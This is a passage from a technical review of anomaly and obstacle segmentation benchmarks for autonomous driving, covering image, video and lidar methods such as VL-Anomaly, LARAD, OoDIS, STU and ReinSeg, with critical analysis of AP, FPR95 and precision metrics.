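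They claim the lowest average FPR95 over five test sets, 2.5%. The closest rival is UNO, a mask-based method trained on more street images and more varied outliers. Their table gives UNO an average of 3.5%, but it lists UNO's results on only four of the sets, and those average 2.4%. Their own method averages 2.8% on those four, so UNO is ahead where the two can be compared.

Hölle and colleagues tried six of DINOv2's 24 layers and got the best results from the 16th and 21st rather than the last, although they measured this on the ten public images of the anomaly track. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) takes the idea further with a pipeline that uses features from InternImage, another large network, with no extra training.

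### Turning a rough score into a mask

Feature methods give blocky or fragmented anomaly maps. S2M, the method in *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object*, gets cleaner outlines by using the anomaly scores to place box prompts for a segmenter such as SAM. This improved both component F1 and IoU, the latter by about 20% on average. The segmenter doesn't determine whether an object is an anomaly, so S2M may neatly outline a puddle that the score map highlights, and it places no box around a crate that the map misses.

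*OoDDINO* combines the scores of RPL, the method with a small residual branch, with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. This raises AP over RPL from 85.9 to 94.5 on RoadObstacle21, but only from 83.5 to 85.6 on RoadAnomaly21. The larger gain is on the track with small objects, where a rough map hurts results most.

DetSeg, the method in *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty*, first detects every object in the scene and then discards the boxes that belong to known classes. This avoids false outlines along class borders, but it depends on the detector finding the object. According to *OoDIS*, current detectors, including open-vocabulary ones that accept any text description, are clearly poor at finding anomalies in difficult conditions.

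### VL-Anomaly and class names

CLIP contains an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. VL-Anomaly, published by He and colleagues in March 2026, uses CLIP to stop a network from flagging ordinary sky and trees whose texture is unusual. It builds on Mask2Anomaly, which already uses outlier training, and adds a module that aligns Mask2Anomaly's image features with CLIP's embeddings of the 19 class names.

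Each class gets a text prompt made of 16 learned vectors followed by the class name. The alignment loss for a pixel with features v and correct class y is

L = −ln [exp(sim(v, t_y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(v, tₖ)/τ)]

where tₖ is the text embedding of class k, sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a learned temperature. A road pixel lowers this loss by moving closer to the text for "road" and away from the other 18. A similar loss applies to the vectors from which the network predicts its masks. The final score combines three signals:

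s = 1 − max_k (0.7 × confidence_k + 0.2 × text similarity_k + 0.1 × image similarity_k)

He et al. combine three weighted scores. The first is the segmentation network's own confidence, and the second compares the pixel with the class text. The third compares the whole image with the class text, so it gives each class the same score at every pixel and can only favour some classes over others. The researchers set the weights by hand using several datasets, and they name this as a limitation.

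| Test set | AP, Mask2Anomaly | AP, VL-Anomaly | FPR95, Mask2Anomaly | FPR95, VL-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 79.7 | 79.2 | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7 | 95.1 | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 46.0 | 69.5 | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| FS Static, validation | 90.4 | 90.7 | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The two large gains are less secure than they look. The 6.4-point gain on RoadAnomaly21 comes from a table that also gives Mask2Anomaly a ROC area of 99.7% on that benchmark, which is impossible with its FPR95 of 14.6%. The lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous pixels each score below at least 14.6% of the normal ones, so the area can't exceed 1 − 0.05 × 0.146, or 99.3%. The row must mix results from different images or models. Its AP and FPR95 match the official test scores, but He and colleagues had labels only for the validation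 images. VL-Anomaly's 95.1 could therefore come from the 10 public images, in which case the comparison is between two different sets of images.

VL-Anomaly's gain over Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, from an AP of 46.0 to 69.5, depends on which figure for Mask2Anomaly is right. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* lists Mask2Anomaly at an AP of 69.4 and an FPR95 of 9.5% on the same validation set, practically the same as VL-Anomaly. The two AP figures may belong to different versions of Mask2Anomaly.

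He and colleagues' ablation on that set still shows what each part does within their own set-up.

| Version | AP | FPR95 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 46.0 | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| With text similarity, simple projection and hand-written prompts | 60.1 | 13.4% | 8.3 |
| With the alignment module instead of the projection | 64.0 | 9.2% | 7.9 |
| With learned prompts | 69.7 | 9.2% | 7.9 |
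| With whole-image similarity (full method) | 69.5 | 8.4% | 6.7 |

Text similarity raises AP because it leaves fewer false positives among the highest-scoring pixels. But it also roughly doubles FPR95, even though the method is meant to reduce false positives. The lowest-scoring obstacle pixels become harder to separate from the street. Aligning the masks as well as the pixels adds only 0.1 to AP.

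### Gaps in the road

In July 2026, Zhiran Yan and Gordon Elger published the method with query-guided polygons, which needs no retraining or outlier images. It builds on Maskomaly, which scores anomalies from the masks of a Mask2Former network. One of the network's 100 mask predictors, number 20, consistently marks the road. The method fills in the outline of this mask to get a polygon, and any area inside the polygon that the mask leaves out becomes a candidate. CLIP then compares a crop of each candidate with 19 prompts such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any prompt gets more than 80% confidence, the candidate counts as known. Otherwise, its pixels get an anomaly score of 0.99.

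The 19 prompts recreate the closed-set problem because softmax makes their probabilities sum to one. Suppose a crate has a similarity of 0.24 to the car prompt and 0.18 to each of the others. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so "car" gets 96% and the method does not flag the crate. Adding a prompt such as "an unexpected object on the road", with a similarity of 0.25, lowers "car" to 27%, and the method flags the crate. Yan and Elger offer such prompts as an option.

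| Public images | AP, Maskomaly | AP, polygon method | AP, with extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 17.2 | 67.4 | 75.0 |
| FS Static | 53.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| RoadAnomaly | 73.2 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| RoadAnomaly21 (10 images) | 94.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| RoadObstacle21 (30 images) | 88.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 |

The gains are largest for small objects on a plain road, which is the case the polygon was designed for. The table includes no version without CLIP, so it can't show whether the holes or the text check produced most of the gains. The AP of 75.0 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found is the highest in Yan and Elger's table, but Mu and colleagues report 77.8 for LARAD. The method relies on fixed predictor numbers, four of which Maskomaly's developers picked because they responded to anomalies, so a retrained network would probably need a new selection.

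### LARAD and misplaced objects

LARAD, also from July 2026, adds a trainable branch to a frozen segmentation network that was initialized with DINOv2 weights. Mu and colleagues argue that pasted COCO objects teach networks to look for strange textures, but an ordinary-looking object such as a traffic cone can be dangerous when it is in the lane. They therefore built Logic-6K, a training set of more than 6,000 Cityscapes images with background objects from the same dataset placed on the road. People removed implausible results, such as floating objects.

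The branch has its own mask predictors and a layer that passes information between neighbouring patches to take the surroundings into account. The ablations use the original RoadAnomaly set, on which the full method has an FPR95 of 4.0%.

| Version | AP |
|---|---|
| Full method | 94.1 |
| Anomaly branch shares the ordinary mask predictors | 91.4 |
| No exchange between neighbouring patches | 92.3 |
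| No softmax map to guide the search | 93.3 |
| Trained without Logic-6K | 92.1 |
| Trained only on pasted COCO objects | 89.4 |

Training data matters more than any single component. KITTI-AR, a set with more realistic road anomalies, adds 2.7 points, and Logic-6K adds another 2.1. Mu and colleagues read the Logic-6K gain as evidence that the network has learned spatial logic. RoadAnomaly isn't a good test of this, since most of its objects are unusual wherever they stand. Logic-6K also uses objects from the Cityscapes void class "static", and SynBoost had already gained a lot from void objects without moving them, so void objects alone may explain some of the gain. A set of cones and bins, photographed both in the lane and beside it, would test the claim directly.

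### The best scores on the two tracks

The next table gives the highest official SegmentMeIfYouCan scores in these papers and the January 2024 leaderboard. VL-Anomaly's figures are subject to the doubt above, and entries missing from all of these sources could have higher scores. MultiShiftSeg is designed to handle unfamiliar scenery as well as unknown objects.

| Measure | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
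|---|---|---|
| AP | 96.6 (LARAD) | 95.3 (MultiShiftSeg) |
| FPR95 | 2.0% (UNO) | 0.05% (OoDDINO) |
| Mean component F1 | 63.6 (Sodano and colleagues' network) | 70.1 (VL-Anomaly) |

No method leads on both tracks. LARAD has the best AP on RoadAnomaly21, but it beats UNO by only 0.3 points on 100 images. On RoadObstacle21, its AP of 90.6 ranks seventh of the nine methods that Mu and colleagues list. They also report 90.9 and 91.8 for RbA on the two tracks, whereas Hölle and colleagues report 94.5 and 95.1 for what is probably a version trained with outliers.

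The best component F1 is still 33 points below the best AP on RoadAnomaly21 and 25 points below it on RoadObstacle21, but the two measures don't share a scale, so the size of the gap means little by itself. Comparing two methods is more informative. VL-Anomaly's AP on RoadAnomaly21 is 6.4 points higher than Mask2Anomaly's, but their component F1 scores are almost the same, at 48.7 and 48.6. He and colleagues call 48.7 the best F1 on this track, but their table lists Maskomaly at 49.9, and two years earlier Sodano and colleagues' network had scored far higher than either.

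This is partly because anomalies often have ordinary parts. Hölle and colleagues' method leaves out the tyres of an unusual trailer, because Cityscapes vehicles have tyres too. The remaining pixels can still rank near the top and give a high AP, while the incomplete mask fails the stricter overlap thresholds. LARAD might do better, since it predicts whole masks, but Mu and colleagues report no component scores.

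### Run time

De Martino and colleagues set a target of 25 images per second for use in a vehicle. Most of these methods are much slower, even on graphics cards that few cars would carry.

| Method | Images per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| S2M | 3.6 | RTX A5000 |
| VL-Anomaly | 6.7 | RTX 3090 |
| LARAD | 13.8 | RTX 4090 |
| PixOOD, small DINOv2, original scoring code | 4.2 | Jetson AGX Orin (embedded) |
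| PixOOD, small DINOv2, accelerated | 75.1 | Jetson AGX Orin (embedded) |

Yan and Elger call their method lightweight but give no run time. The accelerated PixOOD gains most of its speed by moving the scoring onto the graphics processor and compiling the network for the hardware. However, its speed of 75 images per second is for images shrunk to 640 pixels wide, while its AP of 87.5 on Lost and Found is for images 2,048 pixels wide. Shrinking would reduce the average obstacle in that set from about 52 pixels wide to 16, or roughly one DINOv2 patch. De Martino and colleagues did test several sizes on railway images, where the DINOv3 version's AP fell from 56.8 at 1,792 pixels to 10.6 at 640, and the DINOv2 version's from 43.6 to 39.5.

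### Objects the models have already seen

Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object from a "previously-unseen" category, but a model pretrained on web images has almost certainly seen cows and sofas. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. RoadAnomaly21 consists of openly licensed web pictures, so a large enough training set might even include some of the test photographs.

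Even before CLIP, pretraining could expose segmentation networks to the kinds of objects that benchmarks treat as anomalies. The networks commonly start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs with many animal classes. Foundation models widen this exposure from a thousand classes to nearly everything people photograph.

Exposure during training is also part of why these models work. A plot in *VL4AD* (2024) shows CLIP's image encoder separating familiar from unfamiliar objects better than two ResNet-50 networks, one of which had trained on examples of unfamiliar objects. The unfamiliar objects lie outside the ResNets' classes, but CLIP had probably seen many of them. A model that has learned what cows look like can separate a cow from cars and pedestrians even if nobody has labelled cows as anomalies.

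Testing these methods is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to predict whether a car will notice a cow, because a carmaker can use the same models, which have already been trained on pictures of cows. This argument is weaker for things that people rarely photograph, such as a torn piece of a lorry's load, because a high score on web pictures of animals is weak evidence that a model will detect them. It also doesn't justify having test photographs in the training data, since no car will meet the same photograph on the road.

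The RoadObstacle21 photographs were not on the web before the researchers published them, so if foundation models succeeded because they had seen test images in pretraining, they should do relatively better on RoadAnomaly21. LARAD and VL-Anomaly do, but PixOOD, which is built on DINOv2, scores 68.9 there and 88.9 on RoadObstacle21. UEM, also built on DINOv2, scores 95.6 on RoadAnomaly21 and 94.4 on RoadObstacle21. These results don't settle the question, because object size also differs between the tracks and coarse patches make small obstacles harder to segment.

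None of these papers reports a direct control, such as pretraining the same model with and without pictures of cattle and then scoring both versions on cows. That would take a lot of compute for a model the size of DINOv2, though a smaller model might be enough. Testing on new web pictures, as in FS Web, would rule out memorised photographs, but the pretraining data would still include other pictures of cows.

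## Video, instance-level and lidar versions of the test

To plan a stop or a swerve, a car needs to know where anomalies are, how many there are, how far away they are, and whether an object is the same one seen in the previous frame. A pixel mask of a single photograph shows only where they are. *OoDIS* tests whether methods can separate individual objects, and Street Obstacle Sequences tests whether they can track them through a video. Spotting the Unexpected (STU) adds distance by using lidar, which measures how far away surfaces are by timing laser pulses.

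### One mask per object

*OoDIS* combines the 787 test images of RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found, and gives every object its own mask and bounding box, so each sheep in a flock counts separately. This turns the 262 labelled regions of RoadAnomaly21 into 739 objects. The count for RoadObstacle21 rises from 388 to 557, but part of that increase probably comes from extra images, because *OoDIS* uses 412 test images and the earlier count covered 327. The 85 extra images seem to be the night and snowstorm scenes that Chan and colleagues left out of their main scores, since there were also 85 of those.

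The main measure is instance AP, which counts objects instead of pixels:

1. Each predicted mask comes with a confidence, and the software sorts the masks by it.
2. A mask is correct if its IoU with a true object is at least t, and otherwise it is a false alarm.
3. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is AP at threshold t.
4. Instance AP is the mean over ten values of t, from 50% to 95% in steps of 5.

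The rule penalises merging heavily. A single mask over ten equally large sheep can get a perfect sIoU, but its IoU with each sheep is only 10%, so it matches none of them and scores zero.

Small objects are again harder to match, even more so than under component F1. The 10-by-10-pixel crate, with a mask one pixel too wide on every side, passed nine of the eleven component thresholds but passes only four of these ten.

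*OoDIS* has results for three methods. U3HS uses no outlier images and clusters the pixels in uncertain regions into objects. Mask2Anomaly, which does use them, treats each connected patch of high anomaly scores as one object. UGainS takes its anomaly scores from RbA, picks points spread over the flagged area, and uses them as prompts for SAM.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Mean | Mean at t = 50% |
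|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 27.1 | 11.4 | 27.2 | 25.2 | 42.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 24.3 |
| U3HS | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On RoadAnomaly21, Mask2Anomaly has a pixel AP of 88.7, a mean component F1 of 48.6 and an instance AP of only 4.8. These metrics aren't directly comparable, since random scoring gets a pixel AP of about 14 on that set and an instance AP near zero, but that difference is too small to explain the drop. Strict outline matching doesn't fully explain it either, because instance AP is still only 9.0 when a 50% overlap counts as a match. A method that joins touching pixels into one object also can't separate animals that touch in the image, as in a herd.

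UGainS outperforms Mask2Anomaly mainly on small objects. Below 1,000 pixels its instance AP is 8.5, against 1.3 for Mask2Anomaly, but above 10,000 pixels Mask2Anomaly leads by 32.2 to 17.4. UGainS also makes about 12 predictions per image where there are only about two objects, so more than four fifths of them must be wrong. The organisers set low confidence thresholds, which do little harm to AP as long as the wrong masks rank low, but a car would need some way to discard those masks.

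Some caution about the ranking is reasonable because UGainS and the benchmark share a first author. The U3HS code wasn't public, so the organisers rebuilt the method with help from its developers. U3HS finds the objects in the example images, but its outlines are too poor to count.

Scores fall again when the test uses bounding boxes, to 11.1 for UGainS and 1.2 for Mask2Anomaly. A few stray pixels beside a crate hardly change the IoU of its mask, but they can make its box much larger.

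### Following an object through a video

*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) and CARLA-WildLife (CWL) because existing sets of real images had too few consecutive labelled frames to test tracking.

| | SOS | CWL |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Real roads with staged objects | CARLA driving simulator |
| Sequences | 20 | 26 |
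| Labelled frames | 1,129, every eighth frame at 25 per second | 1,210, every frame at 10 per second |
| Types of object | 13, such as umbrellas, balls and scooters | 18, such as dogs, canoes and pallets |
| Farthest distance scored | 20 m | 65 m |

An average SOS sequence lasts about 18 seconds and starts 20 m from the obstacle, so the car seems to have approached at roughly walking pace. Objects move little between frames at that speed, which makes tracking easier than in traffic. The simulated car drove at up to 50 km/h. Maag and colleagues also filmed 44 sequences with moving dogs, balls and skateboards, but published them without labels.

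Their baseline uses the network trained for maximised entropy, with the filter that removes false regions. It then links regions from frame to frame if their centres are close or they overlap enough, and extrapolates to bridge frames in which the object disappears. The tracking score is multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity changes) / true objects

where each count is a total over all labelled frames. Suppose a crate appears in 50 frames. The tracker finds it in 42, gives it a new identity once, and also flags a shadow in 30 frames. MOTA is 1 − (8 + 30 + 1)/50, or 0.22. The crate still counts as "mostly tracked", which requires 80% of its frames, because that measure ignores false alarms. An object tracked in fewer than 20% of its frames is "mostly lost".

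The baseline looks excellent at the pixel level, with an AP of 85.6 and an FPR95 of 1.3% on SOS, and 79.5 and 1.4% on CWL. Its tracking is much weaker. MOTA is 0.31 on SOS with the filter trained on the other SOS sequences, and 10 of the 26 objects are mostly tracked, 13 partly tracked and 3 mostly lost. MOTA is 0.40 on CWL with the filter trained on SOS, and 24 of the 62 objects are mostly tracked, 30 partly tracked and 8 mostly lost. The objects it loses include flat cartons and crows.

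Simulation is also a weak substitute for real footage when training the filter. Training it on CWL instead of SOS lowers the component F1 on SOS from 50.3 to 35.8, whereas training it on SOS instead of CWL lowers the score on CWL by only two points.

Maag and colleagues recorded the distance to each object. On SOS, AP falls from 82.5 within 4 m to 24.3 at 16 to 20 m, and on CWL, AP is 1.7 beyond 40 m. AP falls partly because distant objects cover fewer pixels. FPR95 on SOS stays between 0.7% and 2.9% at all distances and is highest in the farthest band.

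Requiring detections to persist across frames can help remove false alarms. When Maag and colleagues grouped the detected objects by appearance, they kept only regions tracked for at least 10 frames. On SOS this cut the number of regions from 1,437 to 888 and the average number of object types per group from 2.5 to 1.8. But shadows and manhole covers persist across frames just as crates do. In the unlabelled videos, even a minimum of 25 frames left whole groups of legs, pavements and shadows.

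### Newer video tests

*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* adapts SOS, Lost and Found, and a small-obstacle set from India for video. It also introduces a fourth test, AsRO, with 12,480 frames in 12 sequences from the Chinese ApolloScape dataset. AsRO is much larger than SOS but less varied. Its obstacles are cones, road poles, tricycles, groups of tricycles and dustbins.

The paper measures whether a method marks the same pixels throughout a clip. Video consistency (VC) takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of the clip and computes the share that the method flags in every frame. Flagging the whole image would give a perfect score, so the paper computes VC for the background too and combines the two:

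VC* = 2 × VC(obstacle) × VC / (VC(obstacle) + VC)

Neither measure tracks objects across frames. If a distant crate shifts by more than its own width during the clip, no pixel belongs to it in every frame, so the score excludes it.

The next table compares three methods that see one frame at a time with Mask2Former-Video, which processes several frames together.

| Method | AP, Lost and Found | Component F1, Lost and Found | VC*, Lost and Found | AP, SOS | Component F1, SOS | VC*, SOS |
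|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7.3 | 35.6 | 22.8 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 13.3 |
| Maximum logit | 10.4 | 44.3 | 52.1 | 74.4 | 31.4 | 60.2 |
| RbA | 43.0 | 7.5 | 36.5 | 86.2 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| Mask2Former-Video | 60.5 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 43.1 |

These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that ignoring time makes predictions inconsistent. The video model has the best AP on Lost and Found but a lower AP than plain softmax on SOS, and the maximum logit is more consistent than the video model on both datasets, even though it processes one frame at a time. The paper's own model, built on SAM 2, the video version of SAM, reaches a VC* of 54.2 on Lost and Found, barely above the maximum logit's 52.1, and its component F1 is only 14.7.

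RbA has the highest AP on SOS and the lowest component F1, a more extreme form of a pattern from SegmentMeIfYouCan. Softmax and the maximum logit have nearly the same AP on SOS but very different consistency. The choice of threshold may explain part of that gap, because VC* is computed on a thresholded mask.

### Anomalies in a point cloud

A lidar scan records the position of each point, so the distance to an anomalous point is known. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded scans with a 128-beam lidar that sweeps ten times a second, along with images from eight cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the car.

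STU has 70 sequences with anomalies, 19 for validation and 51 for a hidden test. The team recorded several hours of ordinary driving to find objects that happened to be on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway, but only two of the sequences show such objects. The team staged the other 68 on quiet roads, with two spotters watching for traffic while a third person placed chairs, ladders, surfboards and similar objects. Two additional sequences, which have no anomalies, are used for training and for checking the known classes.

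The known classes are the 19 from SemanticKITTI, a lidar dataset, not those from Cityscapes. SemanticKITTI also has a catch-all class for things such as benches and bins, and the team chose anomalies that don't overlap with it. Scoring excludes objects that appear in the training scans but have no class of their own, such as parking meters. The benchmark's labels reach 150 m, but scoring stops at 50 m because SemanticKITTI's labels do. An object needs at least five points to count.

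At the point level, STU uses AP and FPR95 with points in place of pixels. At the object level, a prediction matches an object if their IoU is above 50%. Panoptic quality (PQ) is the mean IoU of the matched pairs multiplied by an F1 score:

PQ = mean IoU × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

Unknown quality (UQ) replaces the F1 score with recall, TP / (TP + FN), so false objects cost nothing.

Nekrasov and colleagues applied five image methods to lidar and computed all the scores with the same architecture, Mask4Former-3D. The table shows their results on the hidden test. The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1 values.

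| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found | UQ | PQ | False objects per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.2 | 58.1% | 16.8% | 14.2 | 8.8 | 12 |
| Void classifier | 3.9 | 78.6% | 17.6% | 14.9 | 6.9 | 18 |
| Maximum logit | 1.0 | 81.5% | 26.1% | 21.7 | 1.8 | 89 |
| RbA | 0.8 | 100% | 24.0% | 20.0 | 2.7 | 57 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 82.4% | 2.3% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 57 |

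The maximum logit ranks first by UQ and last by PQ because it finds the most objects but produces 89 false detections for each one it finds. Nekrasov and colleagues report both measures but argue that keeping false positives low is important when an anomaly could make the car react.

The AP values are low partly because anomalies are rare. They make up about 0.045% of the scored points in the validation scans, so random scoring would give an AP of about 0.045%. But FPR95, which doesn't depend on rarity, is also very poor.

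Every method performs worse as distance increases. The ensemble's AP is 7.6 within 10 m, 3.4 at 20 to 30 m and 0.03 at 40 to 50 m. The lidar's 128 beams are spread over 45°, so neighbouring beams are about 12 cm apart at 20 m and 31 cm apart at 50 m, where a bucket may reflect only one beam.

Removing the ground from the scan, so that only obstacles should remain, didn't solve the problem either. The software the team tried worked at short range, but farther away, and on roads of varying shape, it left false obstacles or removed real objects along with the ground.

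### Image findings that recur in lidar

Confident mistakes recur, and in one example the network labels a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty. Adding the void classifier's extra class again worsens ordinary segmentation. PQ falls from 60.7 to 48.0 on the ordinary SemanticKITTI classes and from 52.7 to 27.0 on STU's own anomaly-free scans.

The ensemble was close to guessing on images in SegmentMeIfYouCan, but in STU it has the best AP, FPR95 and PQ of the five methods. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that each network confidently assigns an anomaly to a known class, but that the networks disagree about which one. Their comparison is better controlled than the one on images because every method uses the same architecture, so the poor image result may be due more to that particular ensemble than to ensembles in general.

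RbA does much worse on lidar than on images. It gives high scores to points that no mask covers. Its FPR95 of 100% implies that at least one anomalous point in twenty gets the lowest possible score, so known-class masks must have covered those points completely. Nekrasov and colleagues did not include the original RbA's decoder changes, which may be another reason for the poor results.

Image methods can detect some of the anomalies in these scenes. The team ran four of them on the front camera and scored the lidar points in its view. RbA had an AP of 37.1 on the validation set, against 1.6 for the lidar version, a very large gap even though the two figures cover different points. FPR95 was still 62% to 78% for the four image methods, which the team blames on differences between the class lists and on points that don't line up with the image at its edges. For example, Cityscapes leaves the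 backs of traffic signs unlabelled, but SemanticKITTI counts them as known.

Other researchers now use the same protocol. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports scores on SemanticKITTI, treating its "other-structure" and "other-object" classes as anomalies. This takes little extra work but brings back the overlap that STU was designed to avoid. *DriveOSS* adds 52 real scenes with lidar and cameras, including night, rain and snow, and reports that unseen objects remain a major challenge.

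### Adding cameras to the lidar

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, combine the two sensors. They start from LIDO, a lidar method that scores a point by how its features compare with those of the known classes. ReinSeg divides the ground around the car into cells 25 cm wide. Each cell that contains lidar points searches the features of all eight camera images for relevant content, without being told where the cameras point. A small network turns the result into a correction Δf to each point's features f, subject to

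‖Δf‖ ≤ 0.10 × ‖f‖

LIDO's scoring rule then runs on the corrected features. Because the rule relies on features like those it was built on, removing the limit lowers AP from 35.7 to 18.4.

Their protocol uses the 1,960 validation scans and points between 2.5 and 50 m away. Of these 193,879,969 points, 87,499 are anomalous, or about 45 per scan. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents REL, a method that trains on synthetic outliers.

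| Version | Camera images | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | No | 10.7 | 11.6% |
| LIDO | No | 27.5 | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to STU | No | 30.0 | 12.9% |
| Adapted, with ReinSeg's extra layers | No | 33.0 | 11.6% |
| Adapted, with learned placeholders for the images | No | 33.5 | 10.7% |
| ReinSeg | Yes | 35.7 | 10.6% |
| ReinSeg, with the LIDO part retrained as well | Yes | 40.0 | 51.8% |

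ReinSeg's main comparison is with LIDO, but most of the fall in FPR95 comes from adapting LIDO to STU's scans, before any images are used. ReinSeg's AP is 5.7 points higher than the adapted version's. Controls without images achieve more than half of that gain, so image content adds only two or three points. Giving the trained model images from elsewhere on the same drive lowers AP by only 0.7 points, which also suggests that image content contributes little.

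AP and FPR95 rank the methods differently here, as they do on images. REL's AP is less than half of LIDO's, but its FPR95 is three times lower. Retraining the LIDO part gives the best AP in the table but the worst FPR95, and raises mIoU on the known classes from 53 to 79. On images, training for anomalies often reduced ordinary segmentation accuracy, whereas here the training that improves ordinary segmentation makes the last few anomalies much harder to detect.

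### Resampling whole sequences

Zhang and colleagues also give a confidence interval, which few papers on this task do. They compute the AP gain over the adapted lidar version for each of the 19 sequences and average the gains. They then repeatedly draw 19 sequences at random with replacement and average their gains, and the interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. They resample sequences rather than the 193.9 million individual points because neighbouring points and consecutive scans often show the same object, so treating the points as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

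The mean gain per sequence is 3.1 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.5, and 16 of the 19 sequences improve. The headline gain of 5.7, calculated by pooling all points, is above that interval. Pooling gives more weight to sequences with many anomalous points, so it overstates the gain for the average sequence.

The interval accounts only for the choice of sequences, not for differences between training runs, and it compares ReinSeg with the adapted lidar version rather than the stronger image-free controls. The 10% limit is the best of the four values that Zhang and colleagues tried on the same 19 sequences, and they report no scores on the hidden test.

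The ensemble and RbA figures in their results are identical to those that Nekrasov and colleagues published for the validation set, and the STU paper describes that evaluation as covering three sequences, not 19. If that description is right, ReinSeg and the older methods were scored on different scenes, which also weakens the comparison between them.

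## False alarms when almost every anomaly must be found

The retrained version of ReinSeg had the best AP in its comparison but the worst FPR95, and some image methods also have a good AP and a poor FPR95. FPR95 is easy to misread because it measures the share of normal pixels that a method flags, while a braking decision requires knowing what share of the flagged pixels are anomalies.

### From FPR95 to precision

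The conversion needs only two facts about the test set, the share a of pixels that are anomalous and the share n that are normal:

precision at 95% recall = 0.95a / (0.95a + FPR95 × n)

In RoadObstacle21, 0.12% of pixels are obstacle and 39.08% are road. The images measure 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so an average one has about 2,490 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. At 95% recall, maximised entropy flags about 2,360 of the obstacle pixels. With an FPR95 of 0.8%, it also flags about 6,480 road pixels, so only 27% of the pixels it flags lie on an obstacle. Softmax has an FPR95 of 16.6%, so it flags about 134,500 road pixels per image, and only 1.7% of the pixels it flags lie on an obstacle.

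On RoadAnomaly21, maximised entropy has an FPR95 of 15.0%, almost as high as softmax's on RoadObstacle21, yet 52% of the pixels it flags are anomalous. The next table applies the formula to the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues give for four test sets.

| Test set | Normal pixels per anomalous pixel | Precision if FPR95 is 15% | FPR95 at which half the flagged pixels are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
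| RoadAnomaly21 | 6 | 52% | 16% |
| Lost and Found NoKnown | 128 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 326 | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 353 | 1.8% | 0.3% |

An FPR95 of 1% sounds excellent, but on RoadObstacle21 it would leave more than three quarters of the flagged pixels wrong.

The conversion also shows that AP can reveal little about this end of the ranking. These are published results on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, with precision calculated from the same shares. The RPL result is for a version trained with an extra contrastive loss.

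| Method | AP | FPR95 | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon method with extra prompts | 75.0 | 11.2% | 2.3% |
| RPL | 70.6 | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| VL-Anomaly | 69.5 | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly, as run for the VL-Anomaly paper | 46.0 | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The method with the best AP has the lowest precision at 95% recall. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, the extra prompts raised AP but left FPR95 unchanged at 11.2%. The prompts can't help with obstacle pixels that never became candidates, and those pixels probably determine the threshold for 95% recall.

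### How a missed object changes FPR95

Road inpainting has an AP of 90.4 and an FPR95 of 98.9% on the 30 public images of the obstacle track. The next table compares it with three other methods on the same images, using the loosest overlap threshold, 0.25, to decide which of the 45 obstacles count as missed.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Obstacles missed | False regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
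| Maximised entropy | 94.4 | 0.4% | 12 | 0.6 |
| Road inpainting | 90.4 | 98.9% | 17 | 0.5 |
| SynBoost | 81.4 | 2.8% | 18 | 0.8 |
| Softmax | 43.4 | 3.8% | 20 | 3.8 |

Road inpainting has an FPR95 26 times that of softmax, yet it misses fewer obstacles and produces about an eighth as many false regions. More than 5% of the obstacle pixels must have scores near the bottom of the range, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them also flags almost the whole road. Lis and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 99.1% for a version of the method that missed parts of the road and never searched them. Something similar may have happened here, although Chan and colleagues say the method is given the road area in advance.

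A small change in one object's size can change FPR95 abruptly. Suppose the only anomalies in a test set are 20 crates. Nineteen cover 100 pixels each, and all their pixels score higher than every road pixel. The last crate's pixels all score lower than 99% of road pixels. If the last crate also covers 100 pixels, the other 19 contain exactly 95% of the anomalous pixels, and FPR95 is 0%. If it covers 101 pixels, the other 19 contain only 94.95%, so the threshold must drop to include some of the last crate's pixels, and FPR95 rises to 99%. AP is about 95% in both cases.

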